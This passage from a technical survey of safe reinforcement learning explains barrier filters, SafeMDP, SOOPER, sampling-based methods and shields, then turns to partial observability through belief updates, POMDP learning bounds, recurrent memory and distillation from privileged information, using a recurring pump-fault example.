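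Somebody has to write $h$ by hand and provide a model of how commands turn into movement. Kushwaha and Biron also list two unsolved difficulties with strict filters. Sometimes no action satisfies every condition, for instance when obstacles close in from both sides. The filter can also bring the system to a permanent halt. A robot whose goal lies directly behind the post would slow to a stop in front of it, because the filter removes forward motion but doesn't steer the robot around the post.

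Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, used a barrier filter only while training in simulation, in the hope that the policy would learn to do without it. Noisy sensors and limited onboard computing make a permanent filter awkward on a humanoid robot. Alongside the filter, they penalised the policy whenever it proposed an action that the filter had to correct. They then tested the components separately on a simple navigation task, with 1,000 random layouts for each variant:

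| Used in training | Filter on in the test? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | Yes | 99.0% |
| Filter and penalty | No | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | No | 91.9% |
| Filter only | Yes | 98.8% |
| Filter only | No | 38.7% |
| Neither | No | 51.4% |

A policy trained with the filter but without a penalty did worse on its own than one that had never had a filter, presumably because it had never needed to learn to avoid obstacles. Policies learned to avoid them mainly from the penalty. The filter's apparent gain of 0.8 points over the unfiltered policy is small enough to be chance over 1,000 trials, though the gap was larger under random disturbances, at 91.7% against 87.6%.

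Yang and colleagues then used the same approach to train a Unitree G1 humanoid, which ran without a filter. The robot steered round obstacles even when its operator told it to walk into them, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high where a policy without the barrier terms stumbled. The researchers give no success rates for the physical robot. All trial and error took place in simulation, so the real robot never had to explore. Removing the filter also removed the guarantee, and the drop from 99.0% to 92.7% in the navigation task gives some idea of how much worse a policy can do without the filter.

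### Expanding a set of safe states

Shields and barrier filters need a description of the danger before learning starts. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) lets the agent discover where the danger is, if the danger changes gradually from one state to the next. Each state $s$ has an unknown safety value $r(s)$, which must not fall below a threshold $h$. The agent can take noisy measurements of this value at its current state.

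It combines the readings in a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an estimate for every state together with a standard deviation, which is small near states the agent has measured. From these it computes a lower bound $l(s)$ on each safety value. The algorithm, SafeMDP, then repeats the following steps:

1. It classifies a state $s$ as safe if some state $s'$ in the current safe set satisfies $l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$, where $d$ is the distance between them and $L$ is the fastest rate at which safety can change.
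2. It keeps only the states that the agent can reach from the current set and from which it can return through safe states.
3. Among these, it looks for states where a favourable reading would allow it to classify further states as safe.
4. It sends the agent to the most uncertain of them by the shortest safe path, takes a reading and updates the model.

If the threshold is 0 and the lower bound at some state is 1.5, the algorithm treats every state within three metres as safe when $L$ is 0.5 per metre, but only those within one metre when $L$ is 1.5. If $L$ is set below its true value, the algorithm could certify dangerous states as safe.

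Under the paper's assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent visits only safe states and eventually finds all the safe states it could have reached, up to a chosen accuracy. The agent must know $L$, a set of safe states to start from, and exactly where each action leads, so it can be uncertain only about whether the destination is safe.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a simulated Mars rover, the same problem Moldovan and Abbeel had studied, but divided the terrain into one-metre squares instead of 20-metre ones. Within 525 iterations the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. Without the check that it could return, it soon got stuck, and without the safety threshold it tried too steep a slope.

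The rover experiments used much narrower bounds than the theorem requires. After 525 readings, the theorem's bounds would lie several hundred standard deviations from the estimate, too wide to certify anything useful. The experiments placed them about 1.4 standard deviations away and aimed for safety at each iteration, not over the whole exploration. If the statistical model is right, the true value falls below the lower bound about 8% of the time. The experiments also included a safety margin by treating slopes above 25 degrees as unsafe, although the rover could climb slopes of 30 degrees.

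A list of safe states is of little use for a robot with dozens of continuous readings, so *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) expands a set of safe policies instead. Its agent, which also has to learn the dynamics, starts with at least one policy that meets the cost budget. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the task and runs the safe policy expected to reduce its uncertainty about the dynamics most. As that uncertainty shrinks, more policies qualify as safe. After these episodes, the agent picks the most rewarding safe policy.

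With Gaussian processes, ActSafe had no safety violations on two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, but it earned less reward than less cautious variants. Tasks with camera images required neural networks, which start training with no information about danger, so the agent first had a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which safety did not count. The ActSafe paper compares this warm-up to collecting initial data under supervision.

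### SOOPER's switching rule

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) drops the separate expansion phase. Its algorithm, SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), relies on a *fallback policy*, a cautious policy that takes over when the learner's action looks too risky. The fallback can come from a simulator or recorded data, and it may be slow as long as it is safe.

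From all the data so far, the agent fits a model that predicts the next state, $\mu_n(s,a)$, and states its own uncertainty, $\sigma_n(s,a)$. These define a set of plausible models for episode $n$:

$$\mathcal{F}_n = \left\{ f : \left| f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a) \right| \le \beta_n \sigma_n(s,a) \ \text{for all } s, a \right\}$$

The factor $\beta_n$ must be large enough for the true dynamics to lie in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$.

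A fully cautious agent would work out the cost of each action under the worst model in this set, which is too hard to compute. SOOPER runs only the central model $\mu_n$ and adds a penalty for uncertainty along the way:

$$Q_{c,n}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Big( c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda \lVert \sigma_n(s_k,a_k) \rVert \Big) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a \right]$$

In this calculation the agent takes action $a$ once and follows the fallback from then on. Wendl and colleagues prove that the result is at least as high as the worst-case cost if $\lambda$ is large enough.

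During a real run, the agent keeps a total of the discounted cost it has already incurred, $C_t$. It takes the learner's action $a_t$ only if

$$C_t + \gamma^t Q_{c,n}(s_t,a_t) < d$$

and otherwise follows the fallback. Say the budget is 1.0, the agent has spent 0.4, and the cautious estimate for the proposed action, after discounting, is 0.7. The sum is 1.1, so the fallback takes over. With an estimate of 0.5 the sum would be 0.9 and the learner's action would go ahead.

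The estimate assumes that the learner takes one step and the fallback handles the rest of the run. So whenever the rule allows an action, the remaining budget is enough, in expectation, for the fallback to take over immediately afterwards, even if the learner's policy is reckless. Because the rule counts the costs actually incurred during the run, the learner has more room to experiment when those costs have been low so far.

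### Learning inside the model

The learner improves by practising in the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. Whenever the switching rule would call for the fallback, the simulated run ends and the learner receives a low estimate of the return the fallback would have earned from that point. If the fallback would earn 20 and a quicker safe route would earn 30, the learner does better by finding that route. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one that standard algorithms can solve.

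Ending simulated runs at the switching point is important. When Wendl and colleagues let the runs continue, the agent kept incurring high costs in the cart-pole and race-car tasks because its training gave it no information about when the fallback would take over.

The learner also gets a bonus proportional to $\lVert\sigma_n\rVert$ for visiting states where the model is uncertain. This makes it gather data that will shrink the uncertainty penalty and so allow a wider range of actions later. It pursues the task while it gathers this data, unlike ActSafe.

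Two theorems back the method. According to the first, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. The second bounds the regret over $N$ episodes, relative to the best policy that respects the budget:

$$R(N) \le \mathcal{O}\!\left(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt{N}\right)$$

$\Gamma$ measures how much one could learn about the dynamics from the data, and it grows slowly if the dynamics are smooth. If it hardly grew, quadrupling the number of episodes would double the total loss and halve the average loss. The average loss approaches zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of $N$. Very smooth dynamics meet this condition, but rougher ones may not.

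The theorems rest on these assumptions:

- The dynamics, reward and cost change at no more than known rates, and the designer also knows a bound on how complicated the dynamics are.
- Random disturbances are Gaussian and independent from one step to the next.
- The model's uncertainty is calibrated, so that the true dynamics really do lie in the plausible set.
- The fallback keeps to the budget under every model that is plausible at the start. From any state, it also costs no more than the best constrained policy would.
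- The system resets after each episode.

The condition on the fallback is demanding because the learner can take the system into states that the fallback would never have entered, and the fallback must still be able to recover from them without much harm. For example, a driving policy that is safe because it drives slowly may be of little help in a car that is already skidding.

In the experiments, several neural networks learn the dynamics and their disagreement serves as $\sigma_n$, so the guarantee depends on how well calibrated those networks are. Wendl and colleagues also tested non-Gaussian noise by disturbing the actions, which ranged from −1 to 1, by random amounts of up to 0.25, and SOOPER still stayed within its budget.

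### From simulated tasks to a race car

The main simulated test used five tasks, drawn from the Real-World RL suite, the SafetyGym navigation tasks and a model of a race car. Each fallback policy had trained under dynamics that differed from those in the test, for example with a different pole length. SOOPER was compared with three baselines that started from the same fallback policies. These were SAILR, which also hands control to a backup policy, and two standard solvers for constrained MDPs, CRPO and a primal-dual method. SOOPER kept the measured cost within budget throughout training on all five tasks, and on each it matched or outperformed the baselines that also did so.

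In a separate SafetyGym test, the choice of fallback also affected how fast agents learned. Learning was safe with a fallback that only braked, but slower than with one that already included some knowledge of how to reach the goal. Agents that started from scratch did not succeed within the 200 episodes allowed.

The physical test used a remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its fallback came from a simulator based on the car's physics. In five runs with different random seeds, SOOPER ended with roughly twice the fallback's reward, and the reported average cost stayed within budget throughout training. The result also held with a fallback trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving.

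The cost for touching a tyre was the car's kinetic energy on contact, so a gentle touch had a low cost and a fast crash a high one. The car could therefore touch some tyres and still stay within the budget. This is sensible for a toy-sized car, but where any contact would be a disaster, even a gentle touch would need a high cost.

### Checking a policy against many models

A penalty for uncertainty can make an agent more cautious than it needs to be. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, whose team overlaps with SOOPER's, draw a finite number of complete models $f^1, \dots, f^M$ at random and accept a policy only if it stays safe in all of them:

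$$J_c(\pi, f^m) \le d - \Delta \quad \text{for every } m = 1, \dots, M$$

$J_c$ is the expected total cost over a run of fixed length. With enough samples, at least one model is likely to be close to the truth, and the safety margin $\Delta$ covers the remaining difference. The algorithm trims each model to fit new data as they come in.

The agent explores because its policy must be expected to pass through at least a set amount of uncertainty, not because it receives an exploration bonus. Among the safe policies that meet this requirement, it picks the most rewarding. If the most rewarding safe policy already meets the requirement, the requirement changes nothing. Once no safe policy meets it, the agent has learned enough and stops exploring. On the pendulum, this agent reached good performance sooner than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes before turning to the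 task.

The number of models the proof requires grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. For 95% confidence and a complexity bound of 1, the formula gives at least about 440 models in ten dimensions and about 18 billion in 45, the size of the observation in Vignola and colleagues' race-car test. They say that far fewer are enough in practice, and they used an ensemble of neural networks on the car.

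That car also ran at 60 Hz, with three seeds and a starting policy learned from real driving data. It improved on this policy while staying within its cost limit, whereas a version that applied the limit only to the average prediction incurred higher costs during training. The two race-car studies had different set-ups, so their scores do not show which method is better. SOOPER can switch to the fallback during a run if costs mount, but the sampling method approves a whole policy in advance and cannot switch partway through.

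### Average harm and harm that never happens

| Method | Knowledge needed in advance | Promise during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian training | Only a cost signal | None |
| Shield | A safety rule and a conservative model | No violation, if the model is right |
| Barrier filter | A barrier function and a model of motion | The system stays in the safe set, if the model is right |
| SafeMDP | Safe starting states, known transitions, a smoothness bound | With high probability, every visited state is safe |
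| SOOPER | A safe fallback, smoothness constants, a calibrated model | With high probability, expected cost stays within budget in every episode |
| Sampling-based safe RL | A rough model with a bound on its error, a safe starting policy | With high probability, expected cost stays within budget in every episode |

An expected cost is an average over possible runs, so policies that behave very differently can have the same expected cost. With a budget of 1.0, a policy that does harm worth 1 in every run is acceptable, and so is one that does harm worth 100 in one run out of 100 and none in the rest. The high probability in the last two rows is the probability that the average is within budget, so it does not rule out the second policy. Wendl and colleagues estimated costs in simulation by averaging over 128 runs, and that average could be acceptable even if a rare run ended in a crash.

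Discounting further weakens the safety guarantee. In SOOPER's theory, a cost at step $t$ counts $\gamma^t$ as much as one at the start. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash with a cost of 100 at step 500, about eight seconds into the race car's run, adds 0.66 to the total and still fits within a budget of 1.0. SOOPER's experiments measured undiscounted costs, and Vignola and colleagues also leave discounting out of their theory.

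A designer can make a budget work more like a ban by assigning a cost of 1 to a catastrophe that ends the run and 0 to everything else. Without discounting, the expected cost is then the probability of catastrophe in each run. A budget of 0.001 allows a 1 in 1,000 chance per run, which amounts to a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe over a thousand independent runs.

Neither theory covers perfect safety, which would mean a budget of zero. SOOPER's analysis requires the best policy's cost to be strictly below the budget, and the sampling method requires the same of its starting policy. Since costs are never negative, both conditions rule out a budget of zero. Gaussian noise is another obstacle to perfect safety, because it can in principle push the system into any state, whatever the agent does.

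Both teams leave to future work the problem of setting limits on particular states rather than on average costs. They also want to avoid resets.

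## What does an agent lose when it cannot see the full state?

Shields, barrier filters and fallback rules all check an action against the current state, which sensors in a real plant rarely measure in full. An agent that sees only part of the state, like the one controlling the Darmstadt heating network, loses the Markov property. Its earlier readings and actions then contain useful information that the current reading lacks, and it needs some way to combine them.

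### From readings to beliefs

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, has the states, actions, dynamics and rewards of an ordinary MDP, but the agent never sees the state $s$. Instead it receives an observation $z$, with probability $O(z \mid s)$. The best it can do is keep a *belief state* $b$, which gives the probability of each hidden state in the light of all its observations and actions so far. After an action $a$ and a new observation $z$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

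$$b'(s') = \frac{O(z \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(z \mid s'') \sum_{s} P(s'' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}$$

The sum over $s$ gives the probability, before the reading is taken into account, that the action has taken the system to $s'$. The factor $O(z \mid s')$ then weights that probability by how likely the reading is in $s'$, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

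Take a pump with a 5% chance of a fault and an alarm that sounds in 90% of readings from a faulty pump and 10% of readings from a healthy one. If the alarm sounds, the probability of a fault is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.045}{0.14} \approx 0.32$$

Among 1,000 such pumps, 45 of the 50 faulty ones would set off the alarm, but so would 95 of the 950 healthy ones. Most alarms are therefore false. A second alarm raises the probability that the pump is faulty to about 81%, and a third to about 97%.

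The second figure is correct only if the alarm's errors are independent given the pump's condition. If the sensor is stuck on, its second alarm adds no information and the probability of a fault is still 32%, but an agent that assumes independence will believe it is 81%. The calculation also assumes that the pump's condition does not change between readings. With a 1% chance of a new fault in each interval, the prediction step would raise the belief from 32.1% to 32.8% before the second alarm, which would then raise it to 81.5%.

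The belief contains everything in the history that is useful for choosing actions. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, and in principle the agent can solve that MDP instead. But even a single pump has infinitely many possible beliefs, and the agent can compute its current belief only if it knows the dynamics and the error rates of its sensors.

### Remembering and inspecting

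Suppose that repairing the pump costs 10, running it costs 20 if it is faulty and nothing if it is healthy, and an inspection that reveals its true condition costs 1. The expected costs then depend on how many alarms in a row the agent has heard:

| Alarms so far | Chance of a fault | Run | Repair | Inspect, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no reading yet) | 5% | 1.0 | 10 | 1.5 |
| One | 32% | 6.4 | 10 | 4.2 |
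| Two | 81% | 16.2 | 10 | 9.1 |
| Three | 97% | 19.5 | 10 | 10.7 |

If inspection were impossible, the agent should keep running the pump after one alarm and repair it after two. The latest reading is the same in both cases, so a policy that uses only that reading has to get one of them wrong, which is why good policies for POMDPs need memory.

Inspection does nothing to the pump and earns no reward. It is worthwhile only when the chance of a fault is between 10% and 90%, because outside that range the finding is too unlikely to change the decision. Inspection differs from exploration, in which an agent learns the rules of its environment, because an agent that already knew every probability in the example would still inspect.

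RockSample, a classic test problem, has the same structure. An agent moves around a grid containing good and bad rocks and should sample the good ones before it leaves. It can test a rock from a distance, but its sensor is less reliable the further away the rock is, so it has to decide when testing again or moving closer is worth the time.

### Hard to plan, hard to learn

Partial observability makes it harder to compute a good policy, even when the model is known, and it also makes the model harder to learn.

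A plan for a POMDP specifies a first action and then a further plan for each possible observation. With two actions and two observations, there are 2 plans of one step, 8 of two steps, 128 of three and more than two billion of five. Planners can discard many of these, but no known method avoids this growth in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy for a known POMDP is PSPACE-complete. This makes it at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, including every problem in NP. Even finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard.

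The standard example of the second difficulty is a combination lock. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) takes this example from earlier work. The agent starts in a good state and must choose the right action at every step to stay there. One wrong choice moves it to a bad state for the rest of the episode. The two states look identical until the end, when the agent receives a reward of 1 if it is still in the good state and nothing otherwise.

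With four actions and 20 steps, there are about 1.1 trillion possible sequences. The agent learns from a failed episode only that the sequence it tried is wrong, so it would have to try about half of the sequences for an even chance of success. If it could see the state, it would notice each wrong choice at once and could rule out that action at that step, so it would need at most 61 episodes.

Planning is trivial in this example because anyone who knows the model can read off the right sequence. The number of episodes depends on how much information the agent needs, so a faster computer would not reduce it. By contrast, an agent given the exact model of a complicated POMDP no longer has to learn it, but still faces the full planning problem.

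### When observations reveal enough

The lock is hard because its observations contain no information about the state. Liu and colleagues show that learning becomes tractable if every observation contains at least a little. They write the observation probabilities as a matrix $\mathbb{O}_h$ for each step $h$, with one column for each of the $S$ hidden states, and call a POMDP *α-weakly revealing* if

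$$\min_h \sigma_S(\mathbb{O}_h) \ge \alpha > 0$$

Here $\sigma_S$ is the $S$-th largest singular value, which is zero when some column is a combination of the others. The pump's matrix has columns (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), so $\alpha$ is 0.8. If the alarm sounded in 55% of faulty and 45% of healthy readings, $\alpha$ would be 0.1. If it sounded equally often in both, $\alpha$ would be 0 and no number of readings would help distinguish a faulty pump from a healthy one.

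Even when every two states look different, an agent may be unable to tell one state from a mixture of others. Suppose a pump can also be worn, and a worn pump sets off the alarm half the time. One reading cannot distinguish a worn pump from an even chance of a faulty or a healthy one, because both give an alarm with probability 0.5. Two readings can, if the pump's condition does not change between them, because a worn pump gives two alarms 25% of the time and the even mixture gives two alarms 41% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the condition to sequences of $m$ observations, which also covers systems with more hidden states than observations.

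Their algorithm, Optimistic Maximum Likelihood Estimation, keeps every weakly revealing model that fits the data almost as well as the best one. In each episode it picks the model with the highest predicted return, follows that model's optimal policy, and adds the results to its data. If the prediction was wrong, the new data are evidence against the model. Regret over $K$ episodes is at most proportional to $\sqrt{K}$ times a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and observations, the episode length and $1/\alpha$. For the version with $m$ observations, the number of episodes needed for a good policy also grows with the number of possible action sequences of length $m$, and Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth.

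Polynomial growth can still mean a great deal of data. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* that the number of episodes must, in the worst case, grow at least as fast as $1/\alpha^2$. The weaker pump alarm, with an $\alpha$ one eighth as large, could require 64 times as many episodes. When the agent needs several observations to identify a state, any algorithm whose regret avoids exponential factors must have regret of at least about $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ episodes, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ when one observation is enough. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, that is a regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000.

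Optimistic Maximum Likelihood Estimation reduces the number of episodes an agent needs, but not the computation. To find the most promising model, it has to solve a planning problem for each candidate, which takes exponential time in a naive implementation. Planning for a single known model is easier when observations are informative, because a steady supply of them soon outweighs the agent's initial belief, and a short window of recent history is then nearly as good as all of it. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi showed in 2022 that this planning takes only *quasi-polynomial* time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential, if different beliefs always lead to sufficiently different observations. Liu and colleagues prove that this requirement is equivalent to the single-observation version of their own, up to a factor that depends on the numbers of states and observations.

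### What the refuted hypothesis supported

Golowich and colleagues also proved that no planner could do much better than theirs under this condition. Their proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3SAT, the logic puzzle Moldovan and Abbeel encoded in a maze, takes exponential time to solve. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and Lance Fortnow discussed the refutation in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). This removes the support for the lower bound on planning but does not affect the planning algorithm.

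A weaker bound may be recoverable. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of the new 3SAT algorithm as roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$ for $n$ variables. With a million variables, $\sqrt{\log n}$ is about 3.7, so the exponent is still more than a quarter of $n$. A proof that needed 3SAT only to be very slow, rather than fully exponential, could still hold.

The other results in this area still hold. The PSPACE-completeness and NP-hardness results never depended on the hypothesis, though they rule out efficient algorithms only if P differs from PSPACE and from NP respectively, as nearly all theorists believe. The combination lock result is a limit on information, so it requires no assumption about computation. The hardness of estimating a hidden-state model's parameters rests on a separate conjecture, that a parity rule is hard to recover from noisy examples.

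*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under what it calls standard hardness assumptions, a common training method needs more than polynomially many samples even when observations are informative. If those assumptions include the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this result also needs a new basis.

### Memory in practice

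Engineers seldom compute exact beliefs, because they rarely know the probabilities and there are too many states. The simplest substitute is *frame-stacking*, which treats the last few observations as the state. Four consecutive frames are usually enough in Atari games, where a single frame shows the position of a ball but not its direction. For longer histories, agents use a recurrent neural network, which updates a fixed-size memory $m_t$ at every step:

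$$m_t = \mu(o_t, a_t, m_{t-1})$$

Here $o_t$ is the latest observation, and training has to find a function $\mu$ that retains the information the agent will need later. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, process a window of past inputs instead.

It is hard to measure how well such memories work. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined a popular set of tests that hide either the positions or the velocities of a simulated robot's joints. On most of these tests, agents with recurrent networks and partial information outperformed memoryless agents that saw the full state, so their advantage must have come from something other than filling in the missing information, such as the type of network. The width of the network and the number of simulations running in parallel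 also changed the scores considerably.

Tao and colleagues call a task *memory-improvable* only if an agent with more information about the state does better than one with less, when other factors are roughly equal. Their suite, POBAX, consists of tasks that pass this test. In its version of Battleship, the agent fires at a 10 by 10 grid and learns only whether its last shot hit, so it has to remember where it has already fired. Other tasks include RockSample, mazes in which the agent sees six squares in front of it, and walking robots that receive only velocities or camera images.

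The team tested two agents with recurrent networks and one with a transformer, using 30 random seeds. All three did better than a memoryless agent and worse than the agent with more information. One maze was so difficult that the team left it out of the suite. In Battleship, the upper benchmark was an optimal policy based on beliefs, which receives no more information than the learners do. The learners fall short there because they don't fully use the information they have, so a better learner could in principle close the gap.

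Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, tested whether the agent's main difficulty is learning what to remember. They set the weights of the recurrent units at random and trained only the layers around them. They tried two kinds of unit, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which controls how much of its memory to overwrite at each step, and the simpler linear recurrent unit (LRU).

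| Test | LRU, trained | LRU, frozen | GRU, trained | GRU, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest delay with perfect recall (steps) | 512 | 256 | 128 | 128 |
| Mean return, 18 small memory tasks | 0.458 | 0.464 | about 0.435 | 0.386 |
| Mean return, 7 robot-control settings | 831.9 | 791.8 | 842.8 | 772.9 |
| Mean return, 4 games with image input | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |

The frozen networks retained at least 88% of the trained networks' return in every group of tasks, and the frozen LRU outperformed the trained one in two of them. The LRU shows how an untrained memory can work. Each of its components multiplies its previous value by a fixed number $\lambda$, with magnitude below 1, and adds the new input. An observation from $k$ steps ago therefore stays in memory with a weight proportional to $\lambda^k$. With $\lambda = 0.991$, about a tenth of it is left after 256 steps. Since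 different components fade at different rates, the trained intermediate layers can learn to extract useful information from the mixture. Freezing these layers too reduced the frozen LRU's mean return on the memory tasks from 0.464 to 0.392.

The recall test suits this kind of memory because the agent sees one signal at the start and then only zeros, which don't interfere with the stored signal. A plant that produces 50 changing readings every five minutes would be harder. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which agents with frozen networks failed at tasks that required counting. Even so, their results suggest that many benchmarks test an agent's ability to read its memory more than its ability to learn what to store.

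### Learning from an expert that sees everything

Engineers can read the full state from a simulator, even if the real system's sensors cannot measure it. They can use this *privileged information* in training and do without it afterwards. In the most common method, *expert distillation*, they first train an expert that sees the full state, which is an ordinary MDP problem. They then train a student to copy the expert's actions from observations alone. Researchers have used this method successfully for walking robots and autonomous driving.

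An expert that sees the pump's condition repairs it when it is faulty and runs it when it is healthy. The expert never inspects the pump, so a student that copies it never learns to inspect. After one alarm, the student would see the expert repair the pump in 32% of cases and run it in the other 68%. If the student reproduces these frequencies, its expected cost is about 7.6, compared with 6.4 for always running the pump and 4.2 for inspecting it first.

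Cai and colleagues prove that a distilled student can remain worse than the best policy by a fixed amount, even with infinite data. Their example is a one-step problem with two states, two observations and two actions. They also show that distillation works with a polynomial amount of data and computation if the previous state, the last action and the new observation together determine the current state. Under this condition, a student that knows the state at one step can keep track of it indefinitely.

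Many real systems come close to this condition without meeting it. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, studied such cases using simulated walking tasks for a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid. The student usually saw the last three observations. In DAgger, the stronger of the two distillation methods, the student acts for itself, and the expert labels each situation the student reaches with the action the expert would have taken. When the simulated physics was deterministic, DAgger performed best on all three tasks and learned faster than ordinary reinforcement learning without privileged information.

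Song and colleagues then added random noise to the motors of the humanoid and the dog. As the noise increased, ordinary reinforcement learning generally caught up with distillation and then outperformed it. A longer history sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help distillation.

Their theory explains the difference with a model in which each observation identifies the state correctly, except that with probability $\delta$ it may be misleading. If the dynamics are deterministic, they add no new uncertainty between observations, so the student soon knows almost everything that the expert sees. Random dynamics add uncertainty at every step. In the extreme case, where the state is redrawn at random each time, earlier observations are useless and the student misreads the state with probability $\delta$ at every step. With $\delta$ at 1%, it has a 63% chance of at least one error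 in 100 steps. Reinforcement learning is subject to the same misleading observations, but it looks for the action that is best on average given what the agent can see, rather than trying to match an expert that sees more.

A student can also learn more from an expert trained with more motor noise than the target environment has. For a target environment with a noise level of 0.2, Song and colleagues trained experts at levels from 0.1 to 0.5. Copying some of the experts trained above 0.2 gave better results than copying the one trained at 0.2, substantially for the humanoid and modestly for the dog. An expert trained with more noise behaves more similarly in neighbouring states, so it matters less if the student confuses them. The effect disappeared when the target environment had no noise.

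The main alternative, the *asymmetric actor-critic*, gives the state only to the critic, the network that estimates values during training. The actor, which chooses actions, receives only observations throughout, so it can learn to inspect when inspecting helps. Cai and colleagues point out that a critic given only the state produces biased estimates, because the actor's future behaviour also depends on what it has observed. The critic therefore needs the history as well.

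### Filters that read the wrong state

Errors about the state are most serious in the component that is supposed to prevent harm. The barrier filter in the earlier example limited a robot's speed towards a post, in metres per second, to its distance from the post in metres. Suppose the distance sensor sticks at 0.5 metres just as the robot reaches that distance. The filter keeps allowing 0.5 metres per second, so the robot can hit the post at that speed one second later. Every command passes the safety check because the filter uses the stuck reading instead of the true distance.

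Smaller errors do less damage. If the sensor overstates the distance by 10 centimetres, the robot can reach the post at 0.1 metres per second, and a safety margin of 10 centimetres would prevent contact. Preventing the first collision would have required a margin at least as large as the stuck reading. A filter's guarantee applies to the state it receives, so it protects the real system only as far as that state matches the real one.

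A shield that acts on the most likely state can still break a safety rule. Suppose the rule is never to run a faulty pump at full speed. After one alarm, the pump is probably healthy, so the shield would allow full speed, breaking the rule in the 32% of such cases where the pump is faulty.

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, use a shield that keeps track of every state the agent might be in. This set, the *belief support* $B$, contains all states with a probability above zero. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the shield updates it:

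$$B' = \{\, s' : P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B, \text{ and } O(z \mid s') > 0 \,\}$$

The shield allows an action only if some safe way of continuing will remain, whichever of these states is the true one and whatever the agent observes next. In one of the paper's examples, the agent moves around a grid that includes five squares it can enter but never leave. The agent does not know which of four places it started from, cannot see its position, and sometimes moves two squares instead of one. If moving left would be fatal from one square the agent might be on, and moving right would be fatal from another, the shield blocks both moves.

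This can make the shield extremely cautious. In the pump example, a faulty pump stays silent in 10% of readings, so "faulty" remains in the set however many quiet readings the agent receives, and the shield never allows full speed. Only an observation that a faulty pump could not produce, such as a clean result from a perfect inspection, removes "faulty" from the set. Shields of this kind therefore work best with sensors that can exclude some states completely.

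Computation is the other obstacle. A system with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ possible belief supports, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for a grid of 64 squares. Computing such a shield is EXPTIME-complete, so provably no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it. Carr and colleagues reduce the computation by dividing the problem into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid. They compute a small shield for each part and include the states just across its border, so that the agent can pass safely into the next part. They report that this keeps agents safe in environments two orders of magnitude larger than other model-based approaches can handle.

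The shield needs only a *partial model*, which lists the possible transitions and observations without their probabilities. But this list has to be complete. If it includes a transition that never happens, the shield tracks some unnecessary states and becomes more cautious. If it leaves out one that does happen, the true state can drop out of the set, and the shield then blocks or allows actions based on the wrong states. In the grid, a slip of three squares would be enough to cause this. Sometimes a later observation exposes the error by contradicting every state in the set, but the agent may reach a fatal square first.

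### Safety learned with privileged information

Most robots have no such list of possible transitions, especially if they see the world through a camera. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to teach an agent safe behaviour in this setting by using privileged information, the true state, during training. The agent learns two models of its environment in simulation, one from camera images and one from the true state, and practises inside both at once. The actor uses only the image model, while the networks that predict rewards, costs and long-term values use both. Training also pushes the image model's internal representation towards one that includes the privileged information, and a Lagrangian penalty of the kind described in the previous section keeps costs down. After training, the agent runs with only the image model and the actor.

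Huang and colleagues prove that the value estimated with access to the state is always at least as high as the value estimated from beliefs. This inequality compares two estimates, not the policies an agent can actually follow, so it does not establish their conclusion that privileged information leads to better policies. After one alarm, for example, someone who could see the pump would repair it only in the 32% of cases where it is faulty, at an expected cost of 3.2. The best an agent without that view can do is 4.2, by inspecting the pump.

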